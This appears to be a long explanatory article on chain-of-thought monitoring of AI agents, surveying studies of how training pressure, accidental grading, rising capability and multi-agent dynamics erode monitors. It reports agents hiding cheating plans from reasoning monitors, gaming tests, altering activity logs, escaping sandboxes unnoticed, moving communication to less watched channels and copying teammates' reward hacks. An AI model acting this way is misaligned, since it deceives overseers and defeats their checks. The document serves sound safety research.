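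The same penalty can belong to different categories on different tasks. Suppose the software company penalises its agents for reasoning about cheating. If an agent can't solve a task honestly, only cheating passes the tests, so it cannot earn both rewards and still describe what it is doing. On a task it can solve honestly, it can describe everything it does without being penalised. Levy's objection to the OpenAI experiment also makes sense in these terms. A monitor that reads actions penalises the cheating as well as the description of it, which reduces the reward for cheating and so weakens the conflict between the two rewards.

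Kaufmann and colleagues tested the scheme on two tasks. In one, a model planted a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in a program, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin's state. They classified pairs of rewards before training models on them. Monitorability dropped under the pairs they had classified as conflicting and stayed high under the others. In the coin task, a penalty on length was a conflicting reward, so a reward can damage monitoring even if nobody designed it with a monitor in mind.

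These results confirm the first two predictions. The third, that aligned rewards improve monitorability, remains untested because the experiments showed only that monitorability did not fall. There may be little room for improvement in models whose reasoning is already transparent.

Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise. Models seem to have a strong tendency to reason openly, which took a lot of pressure to overcome. This may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though the reward favoured it. The scheme identifies which rewards are dangerous but does not predict how much training it takes for the damage to appear. Zhou and Tao's results suggest that this depends partly on chance.

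### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to increase monitorability through training. They rewarded a chain of thought for how much it revealed about the output that followed, without using a monitor or labels of good or bad conduct.

For each task x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning and output. For a pair with reasoning z and output o, the reward is

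r = [log π(o | x, z) − log m] / |o|,

where π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model produces o after reasoning z, m is the average probability of o across all n chains of thought for that task, and |o| is the length of the output. If any of the chains could equally well have led to o, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. Suppose n is 8, and the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. Then m is 0.1875, and the difference of the logarithms is about 1.45. It can never exceed log 8, or 2.08. On average, this difference estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

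Anwar and colleagues added a cap on the reward for chains of thought that were already informative, so that training concentrated on the least informative ones. They also added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, a model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings, which would make its reasoning informative in principle but useless to a reader.

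In one test they started with a damaged model. They had trained it to pass the visible tests on short programming problems while avoiding the alarms of a monitor that read its reasoning. They then trained it further in several ways and measured the results with hidden tests and a fixed monitor:

| Further training | Cheating | Genuine passes | Monitor's sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
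| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The same reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Under the full method, genuine passes rose from 11.2% to 48.6% and cheating fell by more than two thirds. The formula A = ps + (1 − p)f gives an alarm rate of about 1.6% before this training and 13% after it. Alarms became about eight times as common even though the agents behaved better, so a manager who picked the model with fewer alarms would have picked the worse one. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

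Surprisingly, a reward for informative reasoning also improved the model's conduct. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues swapped chains of thought between the old, damaged model and the new one. The gain came mainly from the reasoning: the new model more often wrote chains of thought that the old model would also have followed with correct code. The improvement may depend on the model being able to find honest solutions, and the reward itself does not favour honesty over open cheating.

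The method also worked on a customer-support model that had learned, from documents describing such behaviour, to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the starting model was undamaged. Training barely changed the rate of unsafe answers, which stayed at about 22%, but one monitor's accuracy in predicting them, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64.5% to 69.8%. This is some evidence that training can improve the monitorability of an undamaged model, as Kaufmann and colleagues predicted for aligned rewards. However, this reward depends on the output as well as the reasoning, so it does not fit their categories exactly.

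A model could also make its reasoning look informative by writing more or by copying its final answer into the chain of thought. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the chains in the last row of the table were about as long as those from the full method. Removing copied answers hardly changed the results. Anwar and colleagues have yet to show that the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion, and the method requires a lot of computation for agents that work in many steps.

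Goodhart's law still applies to this method, but now to informativeness, which is a proxy for monitorability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, shows that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The monitor may be unable to extract the information, or may use it badly. The row without the penalty suggests what can go wrong. Cheating was lowest there, but more than two thirds of attempts neither cheated nor solved the problem, and the monitor raised false alarms on a fifth of the attempts that were not cheats. These averages come from only three runs, which varied widely.

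Changing the measure still helps because it keeps the monitor out of the reward. Training gives the model no information about what sets off an alarm, so the monitor, unlike the informativeness score, can still serve as an independent check on whether the new measure is working.

### The dispute over training on monitors

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the OpenAI experiment by proposing a complete prohibition. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) calls a model's output X, the process that produces it M, and the technique for analysing that process T. Mowshowitz's rule is that developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. According to Mowshowitz, a little pressure teaches an agent to avoid alarms by not cheating, but much more pressure teaches it to fool the monitor, and the amount of pressure that does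 harm is "remarkably small".

The experiment does not establish how little pressure on the chain of thought would be safe. The damage appeared about a quarter of the way through one training run with one monitor, and no common unit exists for comparing that point with other runs. Baker and colleagues warn only against strong pressure, and suggest that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep reasoning readable. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". Even a strict ban can fail, since OpenAI has accidentally let graders see reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that episode.

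*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* rejects a sharp line between training on outputs and training on anything else. It argues that all alignment training uses some proxy for good behaviour, such as a judge's rating of an answer, and has worked fairly well so far. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to accept training on behaviour but forbid training on internal states. The essay tentatively recommends training on several strong and varied monitors and keeping others for evaluation, because an agent might find honest work easier than deceiving all the training monitors at once.

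An Anthropic experiment rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for planting backdoors in code without alerting monitors. When the reward included only a monitor of the model's outputs or only a monitor of its reasoning, reasoning helped the model evade that monitor. When the reward included both, the model could not use reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor. This result is encouraging, but Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and Anwar and colleagues observe that recent frontier models can do more without any written reasoning.

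Critics of this position worry about how developers would check the result. Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still look at the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning may still be able to look at internal states, but one who trains on internal states has no deeper level left to examine. An absence of bad signs could then mean that the model has learned to hide them. Nanda replies that internal states offer more than one source of evidence. If training defeats one kind of probe, another may still work, and a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably build a new one afterwards. Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, since these could produce a model whose internal states no probe can easily read.

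Schoen also objects that developers treat a technique as safe until somebody proves that it causes concealment, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. The essay's author agrees that held-out checks are valuable, but would accept ones that resemble the training monitors more closely if this let developers train out much more bad behaviour. One commenter replied that giving up held-out checks altogether would be an emergency measure, and another said that a held-out test should not resemble anything used in training.

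The experiments support the essay on one point, since training on a monitor sometimes improves conduct and a ban would give up that improvement. They support Schoen on the burden of proof. In every case where training on a monitor produced honest models, the researchers knew the models were honest from evidence outside the reward, such as hidden tests or labelled lies. Zhou and Tao's agents show that the monitor's reading alone would not have been enough. A company that wants to train on its monitor therefore needs a second source of evidence about conduct before it starts, and has to show that this source does not miss the same cheats as the monitor.

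## How pressure reaches a monitor that carries no reward

A monitor can stop working even when a company keeps the monitor's verdicts out of training. Training may reward some feature of the agents' work that the monitor also relies on, or a penalty on the agents' answers may change how they reason. A programming error may put text in a grader's input that the company meant to withhold. Agents may also become able to do more of their work without writing anything down.

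### A diagnostic that shares features with the reward

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for sounding like a lawyer. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the number of words, and it ignored whether the answer was right. During training they also logged a diagnostic with zero weight, the *Confidence Theater Score*, which rates how lawyerly an answer looks on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the model before and after training on 320 new questions:

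| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those in the required form | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average Confidence Theater Score | 0.836 | 0.982 |

Before training, individual answers scored between 0.44 and 0.99. Afterwards nearly all scored close to 0.99, so the score no longer helped tell good answers from bad ones.

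The formula for the score explains why. With the averages that Sahoo and Shenk measured on the original model, it is

score = σ(z / 10.8), where z = 0.40(c − 0.25) + 0.35(l − 0.29) + 0.25(w − 10.8).

Here c, l and w are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One more citation raises the score only as much as 1.6 more words, and answers contain far more words than citations. The two-word answer "Answer: Yes" scores 0.445, while a 193-word answer with no citations or legal terms scores about 0.985. In practice the diagnostic measured length. The reward also increased with length, and training changed length more than any other feature.

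A causal influence diagram would show arrows from length to both the reward and the diagnostic, but none from the diagnostic to the reward. The model therefore had no incentive to influence the diagnostic, but did so as a side effect of earning its reward.

The same thing could happen to the software team if its monitor treats good comments as a sign of honest work and the company starts to reward comments because customers like them. Suppose 80% of honest submissions and 20% of cheats were well commented before the change, and 98% of both are afterward. Good comments would then no longer help the monitor tell honest work from cheating, even though nobody had rewarded an agent for avoiding alarms.

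Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be *structurally independent* of the reward, meaning that it should rest on evidence the reward does not depend on. One of their other diagnostics, the Regret Gap, compares the growth in reward with the growth in correctness. It rose during training, as it should have, but it requires knowing the right answers, and a company that knew those for all its tasks would hardly need a monitor. Another diagnostic checks whether citations have a plausible form, such as a year between 1789 and 2025. It was more independent, because the reward counted citations without checking their form, but it was too weak to be useful. It passed all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers on a smaller test set, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

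The study used one model and one training run, and the Confidence Theater Score was a poor guide to correctness even before training, when answers with higher scores were slightly more likely to be wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how pressure reaches a diagnostic through a shared feature than of how much a good diagnostic would degrade.

Accuracy may also have fallen because responses were cut off before they reached an answer. The instructions told the model to put its answer last, and the researchers limited every response to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the limit caused the fall or the model learned to avoid giving a definite answer. The diagnostic would have failed in either case, because it depended on length and not on whether the response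 ended with an answer.

### Penalties on outputs that change the reasoning

After the experiments in which agents learned to hide their plans from a monitor that read their reasoning, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see an agent's outputs, not its chain of thought. The agent could then reason freely, and developers could use its reasoning as a diagnostic. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this training can still remove signs of misconduct from the reasoning, for two reasons.

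One way pressure can reach an unrewarded monitor is through generalisation. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. This could happen even if the reasoning had no influence on the output.

The other reason is that the output depends on the reasoning before it. Write x for the task, z for the reasoning, o for the output and r(o) for a reward that depends only on the output. The average policy-gradient update is

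E[r(o) ∇log π(z, o | x)] = E[r(o) ∇log π(z | x)] + E[r(o) ∇log π(o | x, z)].

The first term on the right contains the reward for the output. It changes how the model reasons, even though no grader has read z, because training reinforces everything the model wrote to reach a good score.

Suppose the software company deducts a point whenever an agent's final summary mentions an edited test file. An agent that openly plans the edit in its chain of thought might mention it in the summary 60% of the time, and an agent whose reasoning never mentions the edit might do so 10% of the time. The first agent then loses 0.6 points on average and the second 0.1, so training gives a half-point advantage to reasoning that doesn't mention the edit. Reasoning that leads the agent to leave the test file alone also avoids the deduction, so some of the pressure may improve the agent's conduct.

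Leaving the penalty out of the first term of the equation would be a partial remedy, because the penalty would then change only the words of the output. This would not stop generalisation, since the reasoning and the output would still share parameters. Preventing that would require some separation between the parameters used for each. The paper tests two mitigations, aimed at the two mechanisms, and reports a *Pareto improvement* over ordinary training, meaning that the reasoning became more monitorable without a loss in task performance.

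These results weaken the idea that developers can cleanly separate what they train on from what they only observe. A reward on outputs always puts some pressure on the reasoning that produced them. How much damage this does probably depends on what the reward penalises. An agent has little reason to sound innocent when a test checks only whether its program works, but much more when a judge marks down suspicious-looking answers.

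### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Developers who intend to keep the chain of thought away from graders have repeatedly failed to do so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases Anthropic disclosed. In the most recent, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

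Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of examples contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 1 in 4,000. A sample of that size would miss the smaller error about 99% of the time. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its case that the models were safe, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

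The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors automatically and found some in its own past training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it says it cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually do damage.

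Redwood Research reviewed a draft of this analysis. OpenAI's case rested mainly on two findings. First, graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not. Second, the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. This score, from *Monitoring Monitorability*, is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by the share of proper conduct it leaves unflagged. For the software team's original monitor, it would be 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

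Redwood Research agrees that this rules out a large effect, but objects that a small one could still matter. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly. With that much noise, OpenAI's comparison could not detect a grader that changed its verdict 1% of the time because of something it read in the reasoning. Training runs at this scale are so long that even an influence this weak and rare might affect what a model learns.

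Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the chains of thought that graders saw, and the graders marked it down only in those cases. Since graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts, this would affect 15 attempts per million. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. If it did, its monitorability score would not change, because the score measures how well a monitor detects other kinds of conduct. The company would have lost evidence about the model's goals, although its monitor might still catch harmful actions as well as before.

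OpenAI also ran experiments to measure how much of this grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of them exposed more samples to the pressure than the training of any released model had, and they did not substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks that others may change at different speeds. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, and it puts the chance that the models learned to suppress mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals at perhaps 3%. A reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would have much less reason to be reassured, since the company did not disclose some relevant facts, including the amount of training.

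Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

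If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behavior was getting worse.

In a comparable Google run, the graders could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although a difference between only two runs could still be due to chance.

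The findings from Google and OpenAI are compatible. Google's penalty targeted the conduct that the reasoning revealed, so a model could gain directly by leaving a hack out of its reasoning. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning, but their scores may have depended little on it. The damage therefore depends on whether the chain of thought affected the grader's score, not just on whether the grader had access to it.

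Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that spillover from rewards on outputs affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It is also concerned that new models could inherit problems from earlier ones, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a later one could learn to do the same even if its own training were free of errors.

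Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an informed outsider, offers a similar guess about Anthropic, whose models seem to put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt suspects this is largely because training in effect optimises against the chain of thought, though not mainly through the accidents. Greenblatt's explanation is that Anthropic's models do not distinguish sharply between the space for thinking and the space for answering, and sometimes think in their answers, so what they learn about answering probably carries over to their thinking.

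### Models that need less written reasoning

So far, training has favoured some kinds of evidence over others, even if nobody intended it to. A monitor that reads reasoning can also lose sensitivity because the agents become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make this possible: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought contains (*controllability*).

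OpenAI found that models get better at working without written reasoning as their *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and developers work hard to lower it because models that predict text better are generally more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve the ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

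*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence from several sources, also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without written reasoning. In it, draganover asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

The change has been fast. In an earlier study of controllability, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and treated deliberate control of it as a future risk. By December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI were reporting that many of the properties that make models monitorable had weakened, some faster than they had expected.

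AISI's figures appear in an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

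However, controllability does not always rise with each model generation. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring controllability did not exist yet.

AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions. Researchers had models try to break out of simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, the rate was 32%.

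Three details of this test limit what it implies for released models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The figure also depends on both escaping and avoiding the alarm, so some of the increase may have come from models getting better at escaping but no better at hiding. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

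According to 凤凰网科技, Google acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken internal monitoring, but their reasoning was transparent in those cases.

To the manager of the software team, a more capable agent can look like a better-behaved one. Suppose the team's monitor is as sensitive as the one in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, catching 95% of cheating when the agent's reasoning reveals it and 60% when it doesn't. Suppose also that agents cheat in 10% of submissions and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If agents have to write out their plans to cheat, the monitor flags 11.3% of all submissions. If a new model can plan half of its cheats without writing anything, sensitivity drops to 77.5% and the alarm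 rate to 9.6%. If it can plan all of them that way, the alarm rate is 7.8%, almost a third lower than it was originally, even though agents cheat just as often.

This has the same effect as Goodhart's law but a different cause. Goodhart's law requires somebody to optimise the measure or something it is built from, but here nobody has rewarded the model for fewer alarms, innocent-looking reasoning or any other feature the monitor uses. The developer wanted a model that predicts text better, and such a model needs to write out less of its reasoning. Similarly, a teacher who checks pupils' working for signs of copying will find less to read as the pupils get better at mental arithmetic, even if the working never counted towards their marks.

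Reward separation does not prevent this loss. Hiding the reasoning from graders protects it against a penalty, and Google's second run suggests that this works, but hiding it cannot make a model write out steps it no longer needs. A monitor's sensitivity measured on last year's agents may therefore overstate its sensitivity on this year's, even at a company that has never made an error in its training code.

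In a real model the causes are hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning that penalises suspicious outputs may also increase controllability, and a model that can work without writing out its reasoning has more to gain from doing so if it expects somebody to read that reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. When OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning. These agents were responding to their knowledge of the monitor, and better prediction of text would not explain the change.

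The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes between a model's *propensity* to reason in writing and the *necessity* of doing so to complete a task. Greenblatt thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly affects the propensity. If so, other training may be able to restore it. Anwar and colleagues found that their reward for informative reasoning also improved monitorability in a model whose chains of thought had become compressed. But a model that writes out its reasoning only because training encourages it could stop when it matters most. Monitoring is more reliable when the task requires written reasoning, and that necessity has not disappeared for long and complicated tasks. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful for misconduct that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their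 own.

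## Monitoring groups of interacting agents

The calculations so far have mostly treated agents as working independently. In a team, agents read one another's code, see which submissions passed, and receive their tasks from an orchestrator. A monitor can then become a poor guide to the team's conduct even if it judges each submission as accurately as before.

### Five failures that need more than one agent

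Four of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law involve at most one agent and the people who regulate it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the list to systems in which several agents each pursue their own measure. Manheim describes a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well harms its own results because of what other agents do, which can happen without anyone intending it. Every agent works from a simplified picture of its surroundings, and it often treats other agents as noise or leaves them out.

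*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system into a state that none of them foresaw. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent i raises its own measure x_i. The result everyone cares about improves with the sum of the x_i up to a threshold T and collapses beyond it, but each agent sees only its own x_i. Manheim's real example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In the software team, suppose the monitor can read 100,000 words of shared log for each task. Twenty agents write 6,000 words each, far below that limit, because detailed logs have been useful in the past. The total is 120,000 words, so the monitor never sees the last 20,000.

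A *coordination failure* is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Manheim describes agents that divide a fixed resource in proportion to what each spends to claim it. If they all double their spending, the shares stay the same and everyone has less left for useful work. The software team's agents might compete in this way for a human reviewer's time by marking their submissions as urgent. Once every submission is marked urgent, the label no longer helps the reviewer decide what to read first.

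In *adversarial optimisation*, one agent exploits the gaps in another's understanding. It may steer the other agent towards cases where that agent's measure is especially noisy. For example, a coding agent that has learned its monitor is erratic on configuration files could take its shortcuts there.

*Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding another agent false evidence or withholding true evidence. People do both to online ratings when they post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from writing reviews. A coding agent could log a test run that never happened, or leave failed runs out of the log. The omission may be harder to detect, since every remaining entry is true.

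*Goal co-option* is the most direct of the five. The opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or depends on, and can change the victim's reward, data or output. If the coding agents can edit the file that stores alarms for the manager, the monitor's accuracy hardly matters.

Accidental steering produces the same regressional, extremal and causal failures as a single optimiser, but no agent causes them alone. Adversarial optimisation, spoofing and co-option are varieties of the adversarial mechanism. The list leaves out groups that cooperate to manipulate a system, although Manheim calls it conceptually complete. Its examples mostly concern one attacker and one victim, or several agents that mean no harm. The definition also fits cooperating groups badly, because coding agents that fool a monitor together may do very well by their own measures. It applies to them only if the monitor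 or the orchestrator also counts as an agent whose own results can suffer.

### Moving to a less monitored channel

The way British banks got round the limit on deposit growth is an example of what economists and criminologists call *displacement*, the movement of an activity to where it is measured less. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, studied it in a small game in which two artificial agents can communicate over a closely watched "public" channel, p, or a less watched "shadow" channel, s. Their condition for moving to the shadow channel can be written as

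λ(q_p d_p − q_s d_s) > (c_s − c_p) + (V_p − V_s).

The monitor inspects a share q of the messages on a channel, and an inspected message leads to a penalty of size λ with probability d. Using the channel has a direct cost c and lets the agents achieve something of value V. The left side is the saving in expected penalties, and the right side is the extra cost of the shadow channel plus the value lost by using it.

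In the game, a sender sees which of four targets is correct and a receiver has to name it. A correct answer earns them 1 point. The public channel is free and delivers 98% of messages, while each message on the shadow channel loses them 0.08 points and that channel delivers 84%. The agents do not know these figures. They start without a common language and develop one by trial and error over 2,000 training steps. Monitoring then begins, and training continues for another 4,000 steps.

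A receiver that gets no message can still guess correctly one time in four. The public channel should therefore give 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.985 correct answers per round, and the shadow channel 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.88. Moving to the shadow channel loses 0.105 points through fewer correct answers and another 0.08 for the move itself, or 0.185 in total. In the simplest version of the monitoring, every inspection carried a penalty of 0.80, and the monitor inspected 90% of public messages and 5% of shadow messages. Moving therefore reduced the expected penalty by 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.68, more than three times the 0.185 lost by moving.

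Another version used a monitor that learned to read the messages. It imposed the penalty only if it could identify the sender's intended target, and it inspected a channel more often as traffic there increased. Under partial coverage, it inspected at most 95% of public messages and 15% of shadow messages. If it read 90% of inspected messages correctly, the saving at those limits would be 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.58, so the agents would still benefit from moving to the shadow channel. Under complete coverage, the limit was 95% on both channels. At that limit the saving is zero, so the agents should stay on the public channel.

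Liu and Xia ran two batches of 20 training runs, with these average results:

| Monitoring | Share of messages on the shadow channel | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | .138 and .138 | .988 and .974 |
| Partial, fixed inspection rates | .801 and .700 | .911 and .914 |
| Partial, learning monitor | .838 and .713 | .905 and .913 |
| Complete, learning monitor | .272 and .263 | .983 and .986 |

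The agents switched channels roughly as the inequality predicts, and they kept solving the task. Even under complete coverage, they used the shadow channel about twice as often as they did without a monitor. One possible reason is that inspections followed traffic, which may have left the quieter channel somewhat safer. With these costs, agents benefit from switching when the two inspection rates differ by about 25 percentage points.

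With the fixed rates, the monitor inspected 78% of all messages before the agents moved and 22% in the first batch afterwards. A manager who counted inspections would have seen a large improvement. The monitor was no worse at recognising misconduct in the messages it inspected, but its sensitivity over a whole system also depends on how much of the misconduct it inspects. That sensitivity is the chance that it inspects a piece of misconduct multiplied by the chance that it recognises misconduct it inspects, and displacement reduces the first factor. A company that tests its monitor only on material the monitor already reads would not notice the loss of sensitivity.

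Complete coverage brought most of the traffic back to the public channel, but the agents kept communicating. When Liu and Xia gave receivers messages meant for other targets, accuracy dropped by about 60 percentage points, so the receivers still relied on the messages. To stop communication, penalties have to make every channel worth less than not communicating. In a further experiment, the sender could stay silent, and any message carried a penalty of 1.10 points, more than a correct answer could earn. The sender stopped sending messages in 18 of 20 runs, but in the other two it still sent them about half the time. A penalty on correct answers backfired, because the agents learned to answer wrongly on purpose. They got 19% and 14% right in the two batches, when guessing would have given 25%.

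This is a toy game, and it shows only that displacement can happen. Liu and Xia built both channels into it, so the agents never had to discover a hidden one. The agents were small learning programs, not language models. None of the 40 runs met the researchers' criteria for messages that the monitor could no longer read, so the game offers no evidence for that kind of evasion. The monitor was also part of the reward throughout. Still, the inequality should apply to any agents that training pushes towards a higher net reward. If the software company deducts points for suspicious remarks in code reviews but never reads the notes agents leave each other in a scratch file, the agents give up almost no reward by using the file, and even a small penalty could move the remarks there.

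### Verdicts that teammates can see

Agents can also change their behaviour without further training, because of what they read while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

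Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

In one experiment, adding a one-line label saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the same cheat from 96% to 68%. But even rejected cheats had an effect. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a sensitivity of over 99%, which is excellent by the usual standard for a monitor. Other agents then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all of them marked as rejected, and 34% of those agents also cheated. The record showed the code next to the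 verdict, so agents could still see a method that worked on a test no honest solution could pass.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the planted honest agents said nothing, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agents' behaviour, so something other than influence could explain part of that gap. The experiments that changed one label at a time are stronger evidence of causation.

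Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 64% of agents cheated, but this fell to 21% when a message in the team chat named the faulty test and repeated the rule. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The placement of an objection also mattered, as a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code had almost no effect.

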